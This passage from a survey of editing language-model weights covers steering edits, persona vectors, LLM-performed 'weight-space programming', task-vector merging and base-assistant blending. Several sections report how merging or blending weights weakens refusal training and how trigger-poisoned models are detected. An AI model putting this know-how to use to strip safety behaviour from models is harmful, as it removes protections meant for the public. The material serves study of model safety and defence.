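Sun and colleagues keep the edit rank-one and instead choose where to apply it. They measure how the usual output of each attention head and feed-forward unit aligns with the steering vector. They then boost the components that point along the vector, suppress those that point against it, and leave those with only a weak tendency unchanged.

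The form of each edit follows from two requirements. The first is that the edit should change a component's output only along the steering direction $\hat v$, and that forces $u$ to lie along $\hat v$. The second is that the push should be large on the inputs for which the component already writes strongly along $\hat v$. They prove that $k = W^{\top}\hat v$ satisfies it best, up to scale. The result is

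$$\Delta W = \beta\, \hat v \hat v^{\top} W$$

with a separate $\beta$ for each component, which is the dial from the amplification formula applied to one small part of the model at a time. It therefore inherits the limit on amplification, and a component that writes nothing along $\hat v$ gets no edit.

At equal performance on other tasks, this beat the best run-time steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The gains suggest that the uniform push wastes much of its strength on the wrong components, but they are only over other kinds of steering and don't show how the method compares with fine-tuning.

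Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that changes to activations and changes to weights are equivalent to first order, which means for small changes, and derive conditions under which steering can replicate fine-tuning. Changing a layer's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ adds $\Delta W z$ to its output for an input $z$, which is itself a shift in activations. This shift varies with the input, but a steering vector can only match the part that stays the same. Gröger and colleagues found that part to be surprisingly large, but they used training to find it.

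### Character

Researchers have edited refusal more than any other behaviour, but character is a more ambitious target. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, automated the search for directions that carry a trait. A language model is given the trait's name and a short description, and it writes contrasting instructions and a set of questions. The vector is again a difference of means. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

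Adding a persona vector while the model ran brought out the trait. Subtracting it suppressed the trait but somewhat reduced general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise have made the model worse reduced its drift towards the trait. All of these results came from changes made at run time or during training, so none is a direct weight edit. The algebra shows that someone with the weights could write such a vector into a bias, since it is a constant addition, but the paper did not test how a model edited this way would behave.

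Lu and colleagues found an "assistant axis", a line in activation space that runs from fantastical roles to the default Assistant. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on other identities, and a hard enough push gave their answers a mystical, theatrical tone. Pushing the other way made them harder to talk into a harmful role. To avoid damaging ordinary answers, they also tried "activation capping", which changes an activation only when it falls outside its normal range along the axis. They made all these changes at run time. The plain push could be written into a bias, but capping has a threshold, which makes it non-affine, so a linear layer cannot reproduce it exactly.

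*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to change a model's character in the weights. The method is to fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtract one change in weights from the other. The difference is a direction in weight space that can modify traits such as sycophancy, and it often generalises further than activation steering. But the holder must first do two training runs. Zhu and Khalili shifted sycophancy in the weights without fine-tuning, but no one has done this for the other traits in these papers, so there is little evidence that a holder can calculate a whole new character.

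### Weight-space programming

In all of these methods, a person decides what to look for and designs the calculation. On 2 November 2026, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported giving this work to a language model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to read, repair and write neural networks without gradient training. They called this weight-space programming and predicted that language models would soon optimise weights by reasoning about them, in place of the standard training algorithms.

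In one experiment, Astra used only raw numbers to identify the game that a small network had learned to play. In another, it repaired a network that controlled a simulated car, which had to reverse before jumping a ramp. The car had failed in all 256 trial episodes, but it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after Astra changed 3.5% of the weights. Astra also wrote game-playing networks from scratch. An edit to a real language model drew the most attention.

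Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.8 billion weights. It can reason at length before answering, but it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics. Astra had the weights in a Python session and some practice problems, and was allowed 50 forward passes, each of which could run the model on hundreds of examples. The successful attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. Astra spent 4.7 of those hours waiting for a service failure to end.

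Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to reconstruct what Astra did. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds gave a loop direction $u$. The output matrix of a feed-forward block is a row of columns $w_j$, one for each unit, and the block's output is a weighted sum of them. Astra subtracted a multiple of each column's component along $u$:

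$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and every column included, this is directional ablation with looping as the target. Applying it to two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Removing a random direction instead gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on the direction. Astra then tried larger values of $\alpha$, which reverse the component so that the columns push against looping, and accuracy rose to 48%. Finally, Astra applied a larger reversal to only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text, and accuracy reached 55%. The finished edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

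The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1%.

These numbers are well documented. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the team released all the prompts and code, and that an engineer at the model-hosting company Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model and re-ran its evaluation. Maier is less confident about how reliably Astra could repeat the result. There was one run for each budget of forward passes, and more passes did not always help. With 25 passes, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10.

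### An old technique applied by a new operator

The team described Astra as editing weights "natively". Wang, Hsu, Wang and Belkin (2026), at the University of California, San Diego, dispute the word in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They show that the edit is a special case of activation steering. It pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. In the notation of the general rank-one edit, Astra found $u$ from contrasting texts and chose a $k$ that was zero except at the selected columns. On this reading, Astra behaved like a capable researcher who knew the steering literature. Its prompt also gave it a hint by naming looping as a possible problem, but included no fix.

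Recognising the method let Wang and colleagues improve it. They kept Astra's direction but trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push, which amounts to learning $k$, and this made the edit more effective. They credit Astra with one good decision, which was to build the direction from short texts it had written itself. This worked substantially better than using the model's own long, looping answers.

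Barry reached a similar view by replacing most of Astra's work with a standard optimisation. Astra had found the direction in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths by trial and error. Barry observed that this choice is a linear program, a problem of minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. It asks for the smallest $k$ that pushes hard against looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones:

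$$\min_k \sum_j |k_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad k \cdot z \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |k \cdot z| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the least push that the holder wants on looping tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the most they will tolerate on the others. No $k$ satisfies every inequality, so the program pays a penalty for each violation. A solver needs about a minute for each run. Barry then tested the edits afresh, including one whose direction came from a simple repetition detector with no language model involved:

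| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Astra's edit held up in the new test, and a calculated edit that changed an eighth as many weights did about as well. Barry's detector took its direction from the model's own answers and did slightly worse on mathematics, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about Astra's short texts. Barry also reports that an ordinary steering vector has the same effect. This is arguably better news than the original claim for someone who holds the weights, because they can get the effect without access to a frontier model, provided they already know what is wrong.

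A separate objection concerns what the edit achieved, since it fixed a problem that the developer's own documentation warns about. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning mode switched off, as it is by default. The sixfold gain therefore raised the model's score to roughly what switching that mode off would have achieved. Curtis Pyke, another critic, found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's predictions.

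Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. They ran the same experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, and Astra could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This is a fair control, and the result agrees with the algebra. Turning down a loop direction helps only where looping hides an ability the model already has. The Qwen edit is good evidence that a tiny, calculated change can alter a model's behaviour across quite different tasks, but poor evidence that such a change can add knowledge.

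### How well models read and write weights

If language models could tell from the weights which part of a model produces a behaviour, a holder could edit behaviours that nobody has studied. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, reviewed the MIT experiments with this possibility in mind. The only networks that Astra worked on from raw numbers alone, without running code, had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the Qwen edit also depended on running the model. Honnibal thinks these are different techniques that should not share a name. In one language-model test, Astra had to identify which of two models was sycophantic. It failed all four attempts when it could analyse only the weights, and succeeded in three out of three once it could see the models' attention patterns.

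In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the experiments on small networks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. So the models do use real information in the weights, though it may be fairly superficial. The networks took a ten-by-ten grid as input, with labelled channels for the player, moving objects and so on, and the first layer's weights form a rough map of where each kind of object appears. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), Goedecke drew that map with three lines of code and argues that a person could identify most of the games from it.

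To separate the layout from the rules, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. Astra recovered every layout but mostly missed the rules. In one game, the player has to stand still to whack a mole, but Astra inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical still. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers without the labels. The model recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle photographs, but also identified networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network, Opus 5.5 still grouped related outputs correctly but named every class wrongly, apparently because it relied on the order it remembered from the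 public dataset. Ahmed tested a different model on different networks and did not test editing, so this does not refute the MIT results. However, it suggests that much of the apparent understanding comes from familiarity with the subject, which would help least with a behaviour that no one has described.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest case. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger word, then tested whether Astra could identify the poisoned model from its weights. Astra succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs when the model had been poisoned throughout training, and in 7 out of 10 when it had been poisoned in a final stage. It never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model did, so someone who wanted to edit out the behaviour would still not know which direction to remove.

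Writing weights from scratch reproduced better. For Breakout, an old arcade game in which a paddle returns a ball, Takehi and colleagues reported that a network written by Astra scored 517 points, against 25 for one that they had trained for 500 million steps. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in the London team's repeats. They did just as well on a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, so Astra was not copying a network it had seen. (The trained network was probably a weak opponent, since other researchers have reported far higher scores from training on the same game.)

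These networks are programs in another form. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original network are nonzero, and they calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Two language models independently translated Astra's network back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Models could write a good strategy as code about a generation before they could write it as weights, which suggests that the newer skill is mainly translation.

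No such short program exists for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit-recognition network without showing it any images, and the resulting networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and training the same network gets 96.7%. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) set Claude Fable 5.2 a similar task. The model could adjust the network's 5,994 weights after seeing its mistakes but could not fit them to the data. It resorted to hand-made filters and templates, which researchers used before training replaced them.

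## The view that behaviour can be moved between models by adding and subtracting weights

Most of the edits described so far work with what a model already computes, but merging brings in a change from another model. If someone has fine-tuned a model for a behaviour and published the result, a holder can subtract the original weights from the tuned ones, which leaves only what the training changed, and add that difference to a third model. Researchers who take this approach treat behaviour as portable. In their view, a holder does not need to understand how a model produces a behaviour, or train anything, as long as somebody else has done the training.

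### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector. If $\theta$ is the complete list of a model's weights, then

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the change the holder applies. Unlike a steering vector, a task vector can change every matrix in the model at once.

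If a model has only two weights, $(1.0, 2.0)$, and fine-tuning moves them to $(1.4, 1.5)$, the task vector is $(0.4, -0.5)$. Adding all of it to the base gives back the tuned model, and adding half gives $(1.2, 1.75)$, midway between the two. Subtracting it from the base gives $(0.6, 2.5)$, which is the same distance from the base as the tuned model but in the opposite direction.

Moving a model's weights in the opposite direction does not necessarily produce the opposite behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tested whether it does in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size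 changed neither number. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of output toxic, and training the model to get worse at predicting the toxic comments ruined it. Subtraction worked better than both of these gradient training methods, although gradient training was also needed to produce the vector.

Adding task vectors also worked. The team had separate image classifiers for eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and identifying cars. Adding two task vectors to the original model produced one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the two separate classifiers' accuracy. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%.

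"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also combines vectors by analogy. To build a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp reviews, it starts with the vector for Amazon sentiment, adds a vector trained on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracts one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. On a mid-sized model this scored 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the Amazon classifier alone and 93.4% for a model fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain is small, but it suggests that someone with access to the weights can sometimes calculate a vector that nobody has trained.

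### Why the models need a common ancestor

Adding and subtracting weights makes sense only if weights in the same position have the same function in each model. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks trained from different random starting weights can compute the same thing with their units in different orders.

Suppose two small networks, A and B, each have two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units. In network A, unit 1 copies $x_1$, unit 2 copies $x_2$, and the output is four times unit 1. In network B, the units are swapped, so unit 1 copies $x_2$, unit 2 copies $x_1$, and the output is four times unit 2. Both networks compute $4x_1$. If their weights are averaged, each hidden unit computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and the output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The merged network responds half as strongly to $x_1$ as A and B do, and it also responds to $x_2$, which they both ignore.

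*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^L$ equivalent orderings of its units, so two independently trained networks will almost never match by chance. Programs can search for the reordering that best lines them up. Fine-tuned copies of the same model don't need this step, because they start with their units in the same order and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

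The small distance matters too. Song and Zheng describe models with a shared ancestor as lying in one basin, a region where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. They give a bound on how much worse an average of two such models can be:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{\kappa}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

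Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\kappa$ limits how sharply it can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage. The bound covers only what the loss measures. If the loss measures mathematical ability, for example, a merged model could stay good at mathematics but stop refusing harmful requests.

### Interference

Changes from models fine-tuned from the same base can still conflict when they are combined. Suppose someone else fine-tunes the two-weight model for a different task and gets $(0.9, 2.6)$, so that the second task vector is $(-0.1, 0.6)$. Adding both vectors to the base gives $(1.3, 2.1)$. The first weight keeps most of the change from the first task. The second weight moves by only 0.1, although each task had moved it by at least 0.5, because the two changes nearly cancel, a problem researchers call interference.

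Several merging methods try to reduce this interference. TIES first discards the smallest changes in each vector, such as the $-0.1$ in this example. For each weight, it then compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones, keeps only the changes on the larger side, and averages them. Since $0.6$ outweighs $-0.5$, the merged vector is $(0.4, 0.6)$, which keeps only the second task's change to the second weight. DARE sets a random share of each vector's changes to zero, so that fewer changes fall on the same weight, and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it removes half of them, for example, it doubles the other half. Both methods choose which changes to remove without testing what those changes do.

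Merging can make a model lose a skill even when the changes being merged hardly conflict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Google model with a billion weights to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse adversarial prompts. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. When the team merged the copies in four standard ways, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the attacks, compared with 88% for the refusal specialist. But their accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, worse than guessing.

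Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal vector being four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer. In a follow-up, they retrained the refusal specialist on a smaller dataset, which shrank its vector. One merging method then recovered some grading accuracy (20.0%) but lost most of the refusals, and the other three still failed at grading. Size therefore seems to influence which behaviour survives without fully explaining the loss. The grading test requires the model to write the correct label, so a merged model that fails it might still distinguish degrees of harm internally.

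### The Chimera models

The experiments so far used small models, and many involved fine-tuning the parents for the purpose. The Chimera models are a test of what someone can do with very large models that others have published. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released several models descended from DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. One of them, R1, reasons at length before it answers, while another, V3-0324, answers more concisely. In *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at the German firm TNG Technology Consulting combined R1 and V3-0324 without fine-tuning.

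Both parents, R1 and V3-0324, are mixture-of-experts models, so TNG could treat the experts separately from the rest of the network. TNG guessed that R1's reasoning ability lay mainly in the experts that process only some of the tokens, so DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera takes those experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It performed about as well as R1 on TNG's benchmarks while writing about 40% fewer tokens. TNG's announcement, *New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model* (2025), reports that building the model took under an hour of CPU time.

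The team also tried many other mixtures and was surprised that none was broken. General ability rose gradually as R1's share increased, but one habit changed suddenly. R1, unlike V3-0324, writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. Mixtures with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote the marker, and those with a smaller share generally did not. A holder who blends two models therefore cannot assume that a half-and-half mixture will show half of each behaviour.

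In July 2025, TNG added a third parent, an updated version of R1. According to TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025), the new model was about 20% faster than R1 and scored significantly higher on benchmarks, though not as high as the updated R1. Outside researchers used it in *IsabeLLM* (2026), which describes a tool that uses language models to write computer-checked proofs. The new Chimera needed an average of 1.06 attempts per successful proof, compared with 1.31 for R1. These averages exclude failed proofs, so they measure efficiency more than ability.

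The Chimera models are good evidence that merging works on models so large that few people who have the weights could afford to fine-tune them, but weaker evidence that it can match training designed for the same goal. Klagges and colleagues cite work by the Kimi team, which compared merging with fine-tuning that penalised long answers and found that fine-tuning produced more efficient models. Klagges and colleagues tested the first Chimera on conversation, mathematics and coding, so their results provide little information about how the merge affected its safety. The model's public description, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), refers users to risk guidelines that Microsoft wrote for a different model based on DeepSeek's.

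### Moving character between models

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested whether personality can be moved between models. They used the Big Five, a standard set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on dialogues showing a low level, then calculated the ten task vectors. To measure the results, they interviewed the models with a personality questionnaire and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5.

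When a single vector was added, the strength of the trait closely followed the scaling factor, with a correlation above 0.9, and agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. The trait kept getting stronger even when the team applied more of the vector than fine-tuning had produced. The vectors also worked in other models descended from the same Llama model. The high-extraversion vector raised a Korean-language version's extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44, although the training dialogue was in English. The same vector raised the extraversion of a model trained to play Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9, and the model stopped describing itself as shy.

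Setting all five traits at once was harder. The average correlation between intended and measured strength dropped to about 0.58 with plain addition and 0.65 with DARE. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave 0.83. The vectors overlapped considerably, probably because all ten also encoded a common style of conversation, and the overlap made them interfere with each other.

Subtraction worked in only one direction. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised it, and the paper's text reports that it did, but the scores in its table fell for all five traits. The models also began to answer that, as AIs, they had no feelings. Sun, Baek and Kim suggest that subtraction removes general conversational ability along with the trait, which would explain why scores fell whichever vector they subtracted. The success with toxic comments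 does not generalise easily for the same reason. A task vector contains everything that the fine-tuning changed, so subtracting it produces the opposite behaviour without other effects only if the fine-tuning changed little else.

### How merging affects safety training

Merging an assistant model with a specialist model may unintentionally weaken the assistant's refusals. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this effect across several merging methods. They merged the assistant version of Llama 3 8B with a version fine-tuned for coding, which had lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and how many problems it solved on MBPP, a coding test.

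| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| Coding specialist | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Merged by TIES | 45.0% | 41.6% |
| Merged by Model Stock | 17.3% | 47.0% |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 14.8% | 47.2% |

Task arithmetic and TIES produced models that coded better than the coding specialist but complied with harmful requests about twice as often as the assistant. Model Stock, another existing method, kept compliance below the assistant's level in this merge, but raised it to 36% when Ma and colleagues merged the assistant with a mathematics specialist. In the Mistral model family, a TIES merge complied with 62% of harmful requests, more than either of its parents (54.8% and 46%).

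Ma and colleagues think standard merging methods weaken safety because they judge a weight's importance by how much it changed and let the changes for safety and for other skills interfere with each other. Their method, LED, uses gradients to estimate which weights matter for each task, without further training, and keeps the important changes separate. It reduced compliance in every pairing shown here, but it did not preserve every skill. The Llama assistant and the mathematics specialist each solved about 80% of a set of school word problems, while the model made by merging them with LED solved 50%.

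*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues cited by Choudhary and colleagues, showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. This matters to anyone who merges in a specialist model downloaded from a public site, because its task vector includes whatever else its maker trained into it, intentionally or not.

The same arithmetic can restore an assistant's refusals, which fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose often weakens. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a second copy of the assistant on a small set of safe answers to harmful prompts. They then checked whether the change in each layer of the first fine-tuned model had drifted from the direction of the developer's own post-training, and blended only the layers that had drifted with those of the safe copy.

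Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics raised its share of unsafe answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE reduced the share to 8.8%, below the original level, while accuracy in mathematics stayed at about 78%. An older method, subtracting the vector of a deliberately unsafe model, reduced unsafe answers to 11.9% but lost most of the gain in mathematics. SafeMERGE needs one short training run to make the safe copy, but users can reuse that copy for other specialised models.

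These results don't suggest that merging inherently favours or opposes safety. Refusals survived in the experiment where the refusal vector was the larger one, and weakened in many merges with a less restrained specialist model. The outcome depends heavily on the choice of parent models and merging method, and for an open-weight model the holder of the weights makes that choice.

### What publishing a base model gives away

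Developers often publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it. Anyone can subtract the base model's weights from the assistant's to get a task vector for the developer's post-training.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, measured what that vector is worth. Working at Meta, which develops the Llama models, they took the difference between the Llama 3 assistant and its base and added it to the newer Llama 3.1 base:

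$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}}^{3.1} + \big(\theta_{\text{assistant}}^{3} - \theta_{\text{base}}^{3}\big)$$

The merged model with 70 billion weights reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average performance. On a test of using software tools, which models normally learn in post-training, it scored 82.9%, compared with 13.3% for the new base and 90.0% for the Llama 3.1 assistant. On competition mathematics, it scored 49.8%, almost the same as the old assistant (50.0%) and well below the Llama 3.1 assistant (66.2%). The vector therefore transferred the old post-training but not the improvements Meta had made since. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, but did not measure how well the assistant's refusals transferred.

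The base model also never had the assistant's trained refusals, so a holder who wants a model without them does not have to remove anything. But a base model tends to continue a text instead of answering it. Blending the two versions produces models in between. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) studied such blends for a legitimate purpose, to undo the overconfidence that post-training causes. An even blend of the two versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 44.1% on a hard knowledge test, higher than both the base (42.4%) and the assistant (39.8%). Its calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was about half the assistant's.

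The blends were much less safe than the assistant. On a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the Gemma assistant scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2, and even the blend closest to the assistant scored only 58.2. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 56% and 59% throughout. The base model already had that knowledge, and post-training had mostly changed the model's behaviour.

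Hu and colleagues argue that this adds no new risk, because the base is public and no blend can be less safe than the base. The first point is reasonable and resembles the argument Arditi and colleagues made for publishing their method, but the second is too strong. In the Qwen family, several blends scored 58 on the toxicity test, slightly below the base's 60. More importantly, a blend follows instructions better than the base, so it could be more useful to someone with a harmful purpose even if its output is no more toxic.

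A holder cannot get a better assistant by adding more than the whole difference, either. When Hu and colleagues added slightly more than the whole difference, the model scored 75.4% on a test of following instructions, but when they added twice the difference, the score fell to 10.3%. Sun, Baek and Kim doubled their personality vectors without such a drop, possibly because those vectors came from much narrower training.

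In all of these cases, the holder's arithmetic is cheap because somebody else has paid for the training. Klagges and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ operations for each weight, and they acknowledge that they could not have built the Chimera without DeepSeek's models. A holder can move a behaviour only if a compatible model already has it. Where no such model exists, someone has to train one, as Sun, Baek and Kim did ten times for their personality vectors. (Whether a merged model can gain an ability that none of its parents had is a separate dispute.)

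## The view that edits only release what training already put there

Merging depends on training that someone has already done, and sceptics think every direct edit is limited in a similar way. In their view, an edit can bring out or suppress what training left in a model but cannot add anything the model lacks, so editing can do less than training. The best argument for this view starts from how little information an edit contains.

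### How much an edit can hold

In a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a direction takes up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per number. Directional ablation can alter billions of weights in such a model, but it uses nothing from outside the model except the direction $r$. Anyone with the original weights could rebuild the edited model from those 8,192 bytes and a few lines of code. The same space holds about 1,300 words of plain English, which is enough to pick out one of a vast number of behaviours the model can already produce, but too little to hold the contents of a pharmacology textbook.

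Even this figure is generous, because the holder calculates $r$ from the model's own activations, and only the contrasting texts come from outside.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this kind of reasoning into a measurement. The hypothesis in their title holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pre-training and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

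$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

If a short program is enough to make a model perform a task, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. No one can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so the team searched for short ones. Some of these gave the model a prompt, some trained it on a few compressed examples, and the longest ones added a trained adapter such as a LoRA.

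A 545-byte program brought the pre-trained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without a program, the pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The program is too small to contain the arithmetic itself. When the team started from random weights, no program they tried got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pre-trained weights.

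These results support the sceptics. A 545-byte program is a fifteenth of the size of one direction, so a tiny edit can change a score enormously. But many of the short programs worked by gradient training on a handful of examples, so a small fine-tuning run adds little information too. The limit applies to any small change, whatever the method, though with training the holder can keep adding data.

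Other kinds of edit can carry more information than a single direction does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss work by Liu and colleagues, who compressed the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is a gigabyte, more than 100,000 times the size of one direction. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this figure greatly overstates what fine-tuning adds, since their own largest dataset took up less than 4 megabytes. On either figure, a task vector could hold new knowledge. The sceptical view therefore holds for merging only if "what training already put there" includes the training of the donor model.

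Optimised edits are harder to classify, because the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much information an edit contains. Astra changed 131,072 weights in the Qwen model, but someone could rebuild that edit from a direction of 1,024 numbers for each of the two layers, a list of 128 columns and a strength, which together take up less than 5,000 bytes. An edit fitted to examples has more free numbers, which can hold new information from the examples. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted an edit to a dictionary of 32 invented pairs, and the edited model could recall most of them. Direct edits can therefore add information. A more defensible version of the view is that an edit adds no more information than its maker supplies, and that the usual calculations use very little.

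### Editing a model that cannot read the script

Testing this claim requires a model that lacks a skill, not one that has the skill but fails to show it. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026, in *Edits Without Abilities*, on the version of Qwen3.5-0.8B that accepts images. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the model. It could read the weights, run Python code and use a fixed number of forward passes, but it could not compute gradients. It worked on six tasks, once with a low limit on passes and once with a higher one. The team kept the final test items on a separate machine, so Claude never saw them.

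An error rate in the table is the number of wrong characters or words divided by the number in the correct text. It can exceed 1 if the model writes far too much.

| Task | Measure | Original model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English documents | Character errors | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| English handwriting | Word errors | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Arabic handwriting | Character errors | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
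| Arabic tables | Character errors | 1.39 | no edit submitted | 1.46 |
| Visual mathematics | Accuracy | 24.8% | 19.9% | 17.1% |

The sixth task, reading Arabic documents, gave mixed results on two test sets.

Most of the gains came from changing how the model wrote its answers. On English documents, its first token usually committed it to web-page format, which the correct answers did not use. It read the documents well once it started in the right format. On English handwriting, the correct answers put a space before each punctuation mark. The agent found an edit that added those spaces, and word errors fell by 40%, while character errors fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. A simple search-and-replace rule improved the practice score more than the edit did.

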